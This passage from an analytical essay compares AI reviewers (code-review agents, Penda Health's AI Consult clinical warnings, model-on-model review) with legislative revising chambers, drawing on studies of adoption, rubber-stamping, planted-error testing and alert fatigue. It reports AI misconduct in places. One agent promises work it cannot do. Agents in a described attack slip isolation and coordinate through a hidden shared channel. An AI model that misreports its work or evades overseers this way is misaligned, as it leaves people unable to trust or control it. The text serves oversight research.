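Programmers often had good reasons to reject the advice. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that received a reply but were never adopted. Of these, 28.7% were wrong or would have broken the code, and another 16.4% were unnecessary or raised a problem the code already handled.

But adoption rates also undercount useful advice. In 24.0% of the 383 cases, the programmer fixed the problem another way, and in 11.2%, the programmer claimed to have fixed it but the researchers could not find the edit. An agent can therefore be right about a fault and still have its suggestion counted as a failure. Cynthia and colleagues found the same problem in 470 comment discussions that were still open. In 114 of them, programmers had accepted the advice without marking the discussion as resolved.

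The most common reason for rejection in those discussions was that the author had written the code that way on purpose (112 cases). Another 67 rejections cited factually wrong or invented claims. A project's most active members said the code was intentional more often (81 of 284 discussions) than other members did (31 of 186). Agents seem to lack knowledge that a project's regular members have. Human suggestions that passed on such knowledge, for example about a renamed part of the program, had the highest adoption rate in Zhong and colleagues' data, at 75.8%.

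AI reviewers can also leave too many comments. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and asked some of them about AI comments. Of those asked, 39% said the AI left too many comments at least half the time, 42% said it commented on trivial points that often, and 54% said it missed something important that often. Cutting the number of comments would not fix those omissions and might add to them.

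Some evidence suggests that unwanted comments make programmers less willing to respond. In Sun and colleagues' study, programmers acted on 12.8% of the most widely used tool's specific suggestions when someone had asked for the review and 6.8% when the review ran automatically. People may ask for reviews mainly when they expect to need help, so the request itself may not explain the difference.

The effect of weak powers is harder to measure. A human reviewer often has a say in whether to accept the change, which gives the author a reason to respond. None of these studies compared the same comments from reviewers with different powers, so none can separate the effect of power from the effect of better advice. However, all four tools that Sun and colleagues traced could only comment, and the best did about 20 times as well as the worst. Quality and presentation therefore matter a great deal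 even among reviewers with the same power.

Giving the agents more power could also do harm. If they could have applied their own suggestions, programmers would have had to find and undo the ones that broke the code. Requiring authors to acknowledge each comment would be milder, but it would take more of their time if most comments were poor. On this evidence, a designer should first improve the advice and reduce trivial comments.

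### Agents that review their own code

In 928 of the conversations Zhong and colleagues collected, an AI agent reviewed code submitted from an AI agent's account. In 872 of these (94%), the same agent wrote and reviewed the code. The true number is probably higher, because programmers also submit AI-written code from their own accounts.

A related change followed 30.9% of these reviews without further exchanges with people, compared with 24.5% when agents reviewed human-written code. The comments may have been better, or AI authors may give in more readily, as many models did in the experiments on disagreement. The study did not check whether the changes were correct. It also cannot show which faults the agents failed to mention, including any that both the AI author and the AI reviewer missed. In Song's experiment, Claude missed most of the errors planted in its own work, even when it reviewed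 the work in a new session.

When people reviewed agents' code, their conversations had 11.8% more comments on average than those about human-written code. Some of the extra comments were the agents' replies, and not all of the discussion was productive. In one case, a reviewer asked an agent to move some edits into a separate pull request. The agent promised to create one and later admitted that it could not.

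### Whether people still review the code

If people approve AI-written code without reading it, the project has human review in name only. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,135 repositories run by organisations that develop AI. It compared early 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

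They used two measures. The review rate is the share of merged pull requests that at least one person other than the author formally reviewed within eight weeks. The comment rate is the number of comments people left on specific lines per thousand lines changed, counting only pull requests that people reviewed.

The review rate for pull requests with no sign of AI use did not fall between early 2024 (about 77%) and June 2026 (79%). The rate for those with traces of AI use was 71% in June 2026, and the gap between the two groups was typically about eight points over the period. The gap disappears when the projects with the most regular contributors get the most weight, so it may reflect differences between projects more than a tendency to skip reviewing AI-written code.

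The large fall was among 42 "fleet" accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their review rate dropped from about 50% to 20%, while their share of merged pull requests grew from 5% to 15%. Across all three groups, the review rate fell from about 76% to 68%, but without the fleet accounts it would have stayed at about 77%. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone, so some may not use AI to write code. In repositories active throughout, the fleet accounts' rate fell much less, to 44% in June 2026.

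By June 2026, the comment rate had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for pull requests without signs of AI use, and to 36% for those with them. Readers can also use the researchers' published totals to calculate the average size of a reviewed pull request and the average number of comments on each.

| Reviewed pull requests, excluding fleet accounts | Early 2024 | June 2026, no sign of AI | June 2026, signs of AI |
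|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines changed | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Much of the fall in the comment rate comes from pull requests getting longer, since comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter. For code with no sign of AI, the extra length would have cut the rate from 3.96 to 2.4 even if reviewers had written as many comments on each pull request as before. The line count also includes automatically generated files, which people seldom need to read closely. But a longer change normally has more places for faults, so we might expect careful reviewers to write more comments on it.

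Reviewers may also be looking for different things. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of those asked said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. Some of the developers they interviewed said AI tools cleared up small faults first. One comment on a bad design can be worth more than ten on variable names. Bodkin and colleagues also left out comments in a review's overall summary, where remarks about design might well appear. A change in the mix of projects is a weaker explanation, since comment rates fell by similar amounts in the 332 repositories that were active throughout.

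The survey by Newman and colleagues also supports the explanation that developers are reviewing code less thoroughly. In it, 35% of developers said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. While 19% said this had become less common since AI-assisted coding began, 47% said it had become more common. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests). These are self-reports from one company, and only 9% of the people invited took part, but the developers had little reason to make themselves look careless.

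### Testing for rubber-stamping with planted errors

The approval rate alone does not show whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping. The opening section explained this for high rates, and it is also true of moderate ones. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 changes, of which 120 are faulty. One reads every change, while the other reads none and objects to a random tenth of them.

| | Reads every change | Objects at random |
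|---|---|---|
| Changes approved | 900 | 900 |
| Faulty changes stopped | 90 | 12 |
| Faulty changes approved | 30 | 108 |
| Sound changes objected to | 10 | 88 |

The two reviewers have identical approval rates, although the second lets through more than three times as many faults. Counting amendments helps only if someone knows which were needed. The figures for the Lords and the Canadian Senate have the same problem.

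Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example of a team whose records show that people reviewed every pull request at normal speed, but nobody on the team knows how their program scores a test run that stops early. The program fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs, so a failed run can rank first. They propose that independent auditors ask teams to explain their work without help from AI, and that a failed audit pause any release that depends on that work. Nobody has yet tried this at an AI company. The audits would test whether people understand the code, but not whether they catch faults when reviewing it.

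Planted errors directly test whether the review works. The designer takes a sound change, makes a copy with one known fault, and puts one version or the other into the reviewer's normal queue. Over many pairs, a working reviewer should object more often to the faulty versions. If the rates are the same, the review isn't detecting the faults. An objection should count as a catch only if it identifies the planted fault, because otherwise a reviewer could score well by objecting to everything.

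The faults should range from obvious to subtle. A careful reviewer may miss a subtle error, but anyone who reads the code should notice that a change deletes the safety check it claims to add. Which faults reviewers miss therefore suggests whether they lacked the skill or time to find the subtle ones or did not read the code at all.

A test with 20 planted errors can expose a reviewer that does nothing, because even a reviewer that catches only a fifth of such errors has about a 1% chance of missing all 20 (0.8²⁰). Finding occasional lapses takes more tests. If a reviewer misses 10% of the errors, 22 tests give a 90% chance of seeing at least one miss. If it misses 5%, it takes 45 tests. Bodkin and colleagues use the same calculation to decide how many random audits a company needs.

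Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers may behave differently if they know about the test. The software must block the faulty copies from being merged, even if every reviewer approves them.

Planted errors can also help show whether an AI reviewer gives bad advice or lacks the power to get good advice followed. Suppose it points out 80 of 100 planted errors but authors fix only 20. Its advice is good, and requiring authors to respond could get many more errors fixed. If it points out only 20 and authors fix 18, even the power to insist on every objection would get just two more fixed.

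## AI Consult in Nairobi clinics: a compulsory pause without a veto

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI reviewer called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during the patient's visit. If it finds a serious problem, the clinician must open a warning before continuing, but can then leave the decision unchanged. In a randomised trial in 2025, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the trial did not show better outcomes for their patients.

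Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete an internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Vyonne Njeri, one of them, said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to consult.

### The version clinicians had to ask for

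The first version, introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button. It sent the visit record, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displayed the model's comments. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits of every kind from February to September 2024.

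Some clinicians asked for help only with complex or unclear cases, not when they felt sure. But confidence is a poor guide to which cases need a second look. Njeri thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The later version of the tool, which runs without a request, prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart problem. If she had needed to request help, she might not have done so for what looked like a cold.

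Clinicians who did ask often ignored the answer, much as programmers ignore most AI comments on their code. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had used the first version. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response.

The clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This gap is less damning than it looks, because when the researchers checked the most serious cases of harmful advice, most involved omissions, such as approving a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician could follow that advice by doing nothing, while following good advice meant changing the plan. The tool helped to reduce a risk in the clinician's original plan in 118 visits. The panel found harmful advice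 in 115 visits, and that advice reached the final notes in 67 of them.

### Green, yellow and red

The second version, introduced in January 2025, works like this:

1. When the clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o.
2. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.
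3. Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.
4. The clinician keeps the decision or changes it. After a change, the tool checks again.

The software can require clinicians to click, but it cannot make them read. It also cannot defeat a decision by delaying it, the way peers defeated the assisted dying bill, because the clinician under review can end each pause at once.

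Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) describes a similar timing problem, in which staff quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

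The answer also has to arrive quickly. When many clinicians began using the tool at once, it slowed down, so Penda rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so even a fast warning came too late. Penda coached them to write during the visit.

Penda took several attempts to set the threshold for a red warning. Gaps in the patient's history triggered red warnings so often that Penda relaxed the rule, even though the missing details were reasonable to ask for. Missing vital signs, such as heart rate, still triggered one, because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them. The first design also had no yellow level, so it could raise a moderate problem only by interrupting the clinician.

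### The 2025 study

Penda tested the second version in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025, giving the tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random. The study covered 106 clinicians, 57 with the tool and 49 without. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579.

OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians read the notes without knowing that the study concerned a tool or which clinicians had it. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

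| Part of the visit | Fall in errors, first month | Fall in errors, from March | Visits per error avoided, from March |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 14% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 14 |

These relative reductions imply that, from March, physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. They found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without it and 49% with it.

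The physicians judged care from the clinicians' notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others, so part of the improvement may be a fuller record of the same care. The ratings were also rough, since two physicians scoring the same treatment were within one point of each other only 67% of the time.

Patients reported no clear benefit. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond. Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

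Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and its reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two of the reports concerned deaths. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red warnings recommending oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red warnings did not yet appear reliably. The other patient, a young adult with chest pain, saw a clinician who had not been given the tool. It ran silently, so the clinician could not see its red warnings. A veto might not have saved either patient, because both needed more care than they received.

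Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked at OpenAI, which supplied the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Ten others worked at Penda. Hiding the groups from the physicians limited any bias in the ratings, but both organisations had an interest in a good result.

### Learning to avoid a warning

Penda ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians without the tool and recorded the warnings it would have shown. This let Korom and colleagues compare how often each group's visits began with a red result and how often they ended with one.

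| Share of visits | With the tool, at the start | With the tool, at the end | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check red in at least one category | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| Last check still red in at least one category | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% at the start, 40% at the end |

In the first month, the warnings made little difference to how many problems clinicians left unresolved. Penda then fixed the technical faults and began a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool. Enthusiastic colleagues coached the others, and managers showed each clinician how often they left a visit in red and how they ranked against their peers. The study therefore cannot show how much the compulsory pause would have achieved without this pressure. Despite the pressure, the clinicians who left the most visits in red got worse towards the end.

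Physicians found diagnostic errors more often when the last check of the diagnosis was red, but still in fewer than half of those visits. The rate was 46% for red, 35% for yellow and 21% for green. For tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns more generally against treating an override as a sign of inattention, because it can be a justified decision.

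The fall in first warnings from 45% to 35% could mean that clinicians had learned to practise better, or had learned what to write to avoid warnings. A change in the tool's thresholds probably does not explain the fall, because the rate in the other group did not drop. The physicians' ratings suggest that at least some of the improvement was real. But the physicians rated the final notes, which included corrections made after a warning, so their ratings could not show that first attempts had improved.

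A better test would be to switch the warnings off for some of the trained clinicians and have physicians rate their next few hundred visits. If these clinicians had learned from the tool, they should still make fewer errors than those who never had it, but if they had come to depend on it, they might make more.

### The randomised trial

The best evidence on patients comes from a later trial of an almost identical tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. The 2025 study also assigned clinicians at random, but the later trial followed patients much more closely and lost touch with only 90 of about 9,700.

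The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. This included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

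After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have had no effect. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the first group and 9% of the second. Michigan Public reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which is the adjusted estimate, not a fall in the raw rate.

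The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. That trial may be hard to run at Penda because it would need a comparison group of clinicians without the tool. Korom told TIME after the 2025 study that the company probably wouldn't want its clinicians to be "completely without this".

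A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged 2,000 of the visits and preferred the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool. But when the researchers checked specific practices, clinicians with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever, and no better at diagnosing high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in children. In an analysis added later, the researchers found that spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

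The trial may understate what the tool can do. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from one another. The trial also began four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the group without the tool may have just spent 11 weeks using it. If they remembered what they had learned, the groups would have been more alike. Still, the trial is better evidence of the tool's effect on patients' health than the earlier study, and it suggests that any benefit within two weeks is small.

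Poor advice does not seem to be the main reason. The panel rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the warnings, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of these responses were unjustified, which must include many cases where the clinician partly followed the advice. A model newer than GPT-4o might give better advice, but clinicians would still have to act on it.

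### Alert fatigue and harder stops

Hospitals have used simpler computer alerts for years, and staff often stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, describe two possible causes. Clinicians may have too much work and too many useless alerts, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make clinicians override alerts out of habit and miss the warnings that could prevent harm.

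Clinicians often override drug safety alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) cites research that found override rates between 49% and 96%. A few bad alerts can account for many of the overrides. At the institution studied in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025), 11 of 1,500 types of interrupting alert produced nearly half of all overrides.

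Making every alert optional would probably be worse. The review of prescribing alerts found that randomised trials supported only alerts that interrupt. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023) likewise found that clinicians responded much more to interrupting alerts than to others. Designers therefore have reason to use interrupting alerts, but only infrequently.

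A reviewer can fix more errors by raising fewer objections. Suppose 100 decisions include ten serious errors. A sensitive setting interrupts 40 decisions and catches nine of the errors, while a stricter one interrupts 12 and catches seven. If frequent interruptions lead clinicians to act on only half of the correct warnings, the sensitive setting fixes 4.5 errors on average. If they act on 90% of correct warnings when interruptions are rarer, the stricter setting fixes 6.3. A person who has to answer an AI reviewer's holds would face the same problem, though an AI author model would not, because it does not get tired of objections.

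By these standards, AI Consult interrupts a lot, since more than a third of visits began with a red result. Some clinicians complained of alert fatigue and of advice that kept changing. Yet in the 2025 study, clinicians ended fewer visits with a red result over time, so for most of them the coaching seems to have outweighed any fatigue. Neither that study nor the trial lasted longer than three months, so neither shows whether clinicians would still read the warnings after several years.

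Penda could go further and block a decision until the clinician resolves the warning. The evidence on such hard stops is mixed. The review of prescribing alerts describes one near-hard stop that caused clinically important delays to treatment. But *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* (2023) found that a hard stop reduced unnecessary tests for a bowel infection, with no reported harm from delayed testing. It was meant only to prevent tests on patients whose diarrhoea had another likely cause.

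AI Consult comments on almost every part of a visit, and the trial's panel judged 4.2% of its red warnings unsafe or inappropriate. With a veto, it could have blocked sound treatment in those cases. The panel also found a large share of clinicians' responses unjustified, but that is a better argument for a smaller step than for a veto, such as asking clinicians to give a reason when they reject a red warning. Penda could try this with half of its clinicians and check whether they reject fewer good warnings without accepting more bad ones.

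## What the cases share and where the comparison breaks

Of the AI cases, AI Consult's red warning is the closest to a suspensive veto, because it briefly interrupts the clinician's work but leaves the decision to the clinician. The table compares it with the other seven cases. The figure for the Lords comes from *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords*.

| Case | Reviewer's power | Last word | Purpose of the delay | How often objections succeed |
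|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords | Amend most bills, or delay them for about a year | The Commons | To make MPs decide again | Ministers accepted 40% of defeats wholly or in substance, 1999–2006 |
| Assisted dying bill | The same | The Commons in law, if a supporter could get time for the bill | Scrutiny, according to defenders; running out of time, according to critics | Peers agreed 3 minor amendments out of more than 1,200, and the bill fell |
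| Canadian Senate | Amend or veto | The Senate in law, the Commons in practice | No set delay, but longer study of difficult bills | MPs accepted some changes on 22 of 28 amended bills, 2015–19 |
| Ali's two rules | Replace the answer, either freely or only after proving a violation | A rule in the software | No delay | Under the free rule, every readable recommendation took effect |
| *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* | Advise | The author model | A second attempt without new evidence | Five models reversed about 19% of their answers, and 70% of the reversals were spoils |
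| Song's pairs of reviewers | Report errors | Nobody acted on the reports | No delay | Not measured; a mixed pair found 57% of planted errors |
| AI code reviewers | Advise | The programmers | No delay | Programmers adopted 16.6% of suggestions |
| AI Consult | Interrupt until the clinician acknowledges the warning | The clinician | To show the warning while the clinician can still act on it | Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of red warnings and partly followed 57.3% |

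These figures can't be used to rank the reviewers, because they measure different sets of objections. The Lords figure covers disputes that mattered enough for peers to win a vote, while the code figure covers tens of thousands of suggestions, large and small. A successful objection also doesn't always improve the result. Zhong and colleagues found that code grew more in size and complexity after programmers adopted an AI agent's suggestion than after they adopted a person's. Some of the extra code may be useful, but the adoption rate doesn't measure how much.

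### What makes an objection work

Objections tend to change more decisions when they come with reasons, when someone has to answer them and when the author expects them.

Programmers acted more often on AI comments that pointed to particular lines and included replacement code. But giving reasons can also make wrong objections more persuasive. In one set of tests in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, five models reversed their answers more often when an expert's disagreement included a short argument, with increases of 12.7 to 35.6 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B reversed 43.4% of its answers and lost 28.4 points of accuracy. The prompts also differed in how much filler they contained, so the argument may not explain the whole increase. In Parliament, opponents can answer an argument before anyone votes, but an author model may see only the reviewer's side, so the reviewer's reasons need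 to include something the model can check.

The Commons must answer the Lords, whereas programmers can ignore the AI code reviewers' comments. AI Consult's history suggests that this duty to answer matters. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of the visits where they asked the first version for advice, but they at least partly followed 77% of the second version's red warnings. The comparison is loose, because red warnings cover only the more serious problems and Penda also coached its staff.

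A duty to answer can also produce empty answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that any checkpoint that shows a person evidence and asks for a decision "may obtain a click without scrutiny". AI authors have a similar weakness. In an earlier experiment, the solver that had to acknowledge each criticism acted on less of the useful criticism. It is safer to require a decision on the objection itself, with a reason that someone can check later.

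Expecting an objection can change the first draft. British ministers listed the Lords' likely objections before introducing a bill, and Penda's clinicians began to trigger fewer red warnings. The prospect of more delay can also win a concession later. In December 2025, to try to end a long exchange with the Lords over its Employment Rights Bill, the British government gave up an election pledge to protect employees from unfair dismissal from their first day at work and accepted the six-month qualifying period that peers had demanded, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK Government blame hereditary peers for workers’ rights vote loss in Lords* (2025). Peers then held the bill up again over a late change linked to that concession. A reviewer known to persist can win more than its first objection would have, but it may also keep objecting after it wins a concession.

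### The missing mandate

Peers and Canadian senators give way mainly because voters elect the other house. In 2018 the Lords defeated the government 14 times on its bill to leave the European Union, and critics accused them of defying the public. Russell (2018) replied that some Conservatives had voted against their own government in each defeat, and that peers had so far only given MPs a chance to make the final decision.

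The Lords give way to the Commons because the Commons is elected, but nobody elects an author model. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), a study of simulated assemblies of language models, points out that the models act without "sovereign political agency or a democratic mandate". That is as true of a model that writes answers as of one that drafts a constitution. The Lords' reason for giving way therefore doesn't apply to an AI reviewer that defers to the author model simply because it is the author.

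The final decision should therefore rest with someone entitled to make it. When an AI agent books travel, the customer can decide to pay more for a direct flight, even if the reviewer thinks it is poor value. The operator, the company that runs the agent, can require the customer to confirm before the agent spends anything. Neither can authorise the agent to use a stranger's card, because the law protects the stranger, who is not part of the conversation.

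Another possible reason to defer to an author model is that it is usually right, but that reason disappears if its track record changes. The Commons, by contrast, keeps the last word even on a bill that the Lords understand better.

A stronger objection is that people with the last word sometimes use it badly. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of smart vending, warns that giving people full power to override an AI system can make its performance worse. That is a good argument for limiting overrides when restocking a machine, because the operator mainly wants the right products on the shelf and can leave the decision to the person or the AI, whichever is right more often. It is a weaker argument when the decision concerns someone's own money, health or rights. A customer is entitled to choose the expensive flight even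 if that is a mistake.

### Constitutions for AI agents

Some researchers have proposed giving AI agents institutions of their own. The most detailed proposal is *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), which is designed for agents that belong to different people and work together online. The agents make the rules, ordinary software carries them out, and humans settle disputes. The rules are smart contracts, which are programs on a public ledger that anyone can inspect.

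At least five agents must sponsor a proposal. The agents then debate it for up to three rounds and vote by ranking the options, and the vote counts only if at least 60% of them take part. Software then checks the winning proposal against a founding contract that humans wrote and agents cannot change. This check covers the budget, the skills the work needs, the separation between the branches and whether the tasks fit together. An agent with no power to alter the content turns the proposal into code, and a final check compares the code with what the agents approved.

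Ruan and Zhang deal with the missing mandate by tying every agent to a human owner, who loses money if the agent breaks the rules. This makes someone accountable, but it is not an election. People who own no agents have no vote, even if the rules affect them. An owner with several agents might have several votes, although agents must put up a deposit to register and the system checks for coordinated voting.

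This process has no second chamber. Its closest equivalent to a suspensive veto is a rule that delays a proposal if agents that seem to vote as a bloc hold a critical share of the votes. The system can also freeze suspicious work until a panel of at least five humans reviews it. Both pauses respond to signs of misconduct, whereas the Lords usually delay a bill because they think it is bad. Ruan and Zhang have planned an experiment with up to 1,000 agents, but had not chosen the main model when they published the plan.

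Two related proposals also leave out a delaying chamber. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which comes from the same project, divides power among a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among people, the state, companies and advanced AI systems. These designs limit what each body may do, whereas a revising chamber is meant to catch mistakes in rules that the first chamber is entitled to make. AgentCity's software would stop a plan that exceeds its budget, but not a foolish plan within budget. Ali's evidence gate leaves the same gap.

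Leading AI models make many of the same errors, so a second chamber of AI agents could delay a foolish plan and still approve it. To justify the delay, the chamber would need human members or agents with different information.

Agents can also adopt review procedures without serving anyone outside their group. Ali cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a shared channel and set up their own conventions for assigning work, placing holds, casting vetoes and stopping. Those conventions helped the agents coordinate but gave no power to the people whose systems were under attack.

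Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues warn more generally of an "analogy trap", in which lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure and miss whatever doesn't fit. They also accept that institutions normally learn by analogy, and their own plan borrows from the separation of powers. Ali makes the narrower claim that the evidence gate does not copy any particular political institution. A designer can borrow a single rule from the Lords, such as a fixed deadline, without assuming that the reasons for the rest of the system carry over.

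### Whether people accept AI decisions more when they can appeal

Nobody elects an AI reviewer, so its legitimacy might rest on fair procedure. Recent experiments suggest that people value having a decision reviewed, at least when the reviewer is human.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. Each person made eight choices between systems that varied randomly in six features. The table shows how each change in a feature affected the chance that someone chose a system.

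| Change to the hiring system | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | +25.7 |
| A human reviews the application again after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | +12.8 |
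| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |

The value applicants placed on an appeal changed by less than three points, within the study's margin of error, as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. If they valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, it should have been worth more to them when the system made more mistakes. Applicants may value being able to challenge a decision for its own sake. They may also have suspected that a company with a bad system would run a bad appeal.

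People's approval is poor evidence that a review works. Applicants wanted an appeal even though the description said only that one was available, not how often appeals succeeded. According to Korom and colleagues, all the Penda clinicians who answered a survey said AI Consult had improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect "substantial". But the later trial found no clear benefit for patients.

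The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals cost nothing and took no time. Most importantly for AI review, the appeals went to a human, so the study is not evidence that applicants would value an appeal to a second AI model as much.

In a British experiment, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people read about officials or AI systems handling taxes, welfare claims and bail. When the text described only AI's benefits, people trusted government more than when officials did the work, but their sense of losing control rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. When the text added that people might not be able to fully challenge AI decisions, the sense of losing control rose to 5.4, and trust fell below the level for officials.

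The study's wording limits what we can conclude about appeals. Warnings about dependence on AI and about its opacity had effects of almost the same size, so people may have been reacting to bad news about AI in general. The researchers also removed the right to challenge a decision, but did not test whether adding such a right would restore trust.

Evidence on human oversight is less consistent. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports an earlier study in which being able to contest a decision made it seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect. Wang and colleagues discuss a similar result from a study of lending and suggest that their own result differs because they told people that a human would make the decision, not just supervise it. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance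 of AI and perceptions of fairness* describes an older experiment on visas and parking permits, in which human involvement helped but cost and accuracy mattered more.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a second look adds legitimacy only if it is "more than theatrical". The company under review should not choose which cases the reviewer can hear. The reviewer needs a timetable and access to the full record, and its decisions must be able to lead to a remedy. The Lords easily meet the first condition, because ministers can't keep a controversial bill from them. A developer, however, can decide which outputs its AI reviewer sees, and could leave out the ones most likely to cause trouble.

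### What a delay is for

During a year's delay, newspapers can examine a bill, voters can write to their MPs, and ministers can negotiate. Ali notes that political oversight can rely on constant inspection or on affected people to bring evidence. A long delay helps these people most, because they may not hear about a bill until the argument over it has started.

A one-minute hold on an AI system's output is too short for anyone to hear about it, so the hold itself has to bring in a person, a test or a document.

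*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows that a reviewer may achieve little without the right information. The researchers tested whether one coding agent could stop another from building on a broken assumption. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Each wrong piece was paired with one in which the same author had carried out the same request correctly.

- The lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code.
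- The strict reviewers, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.
- The models accepted the correct piece and rejected its wrong partner in only 4% to 19% of pairs.

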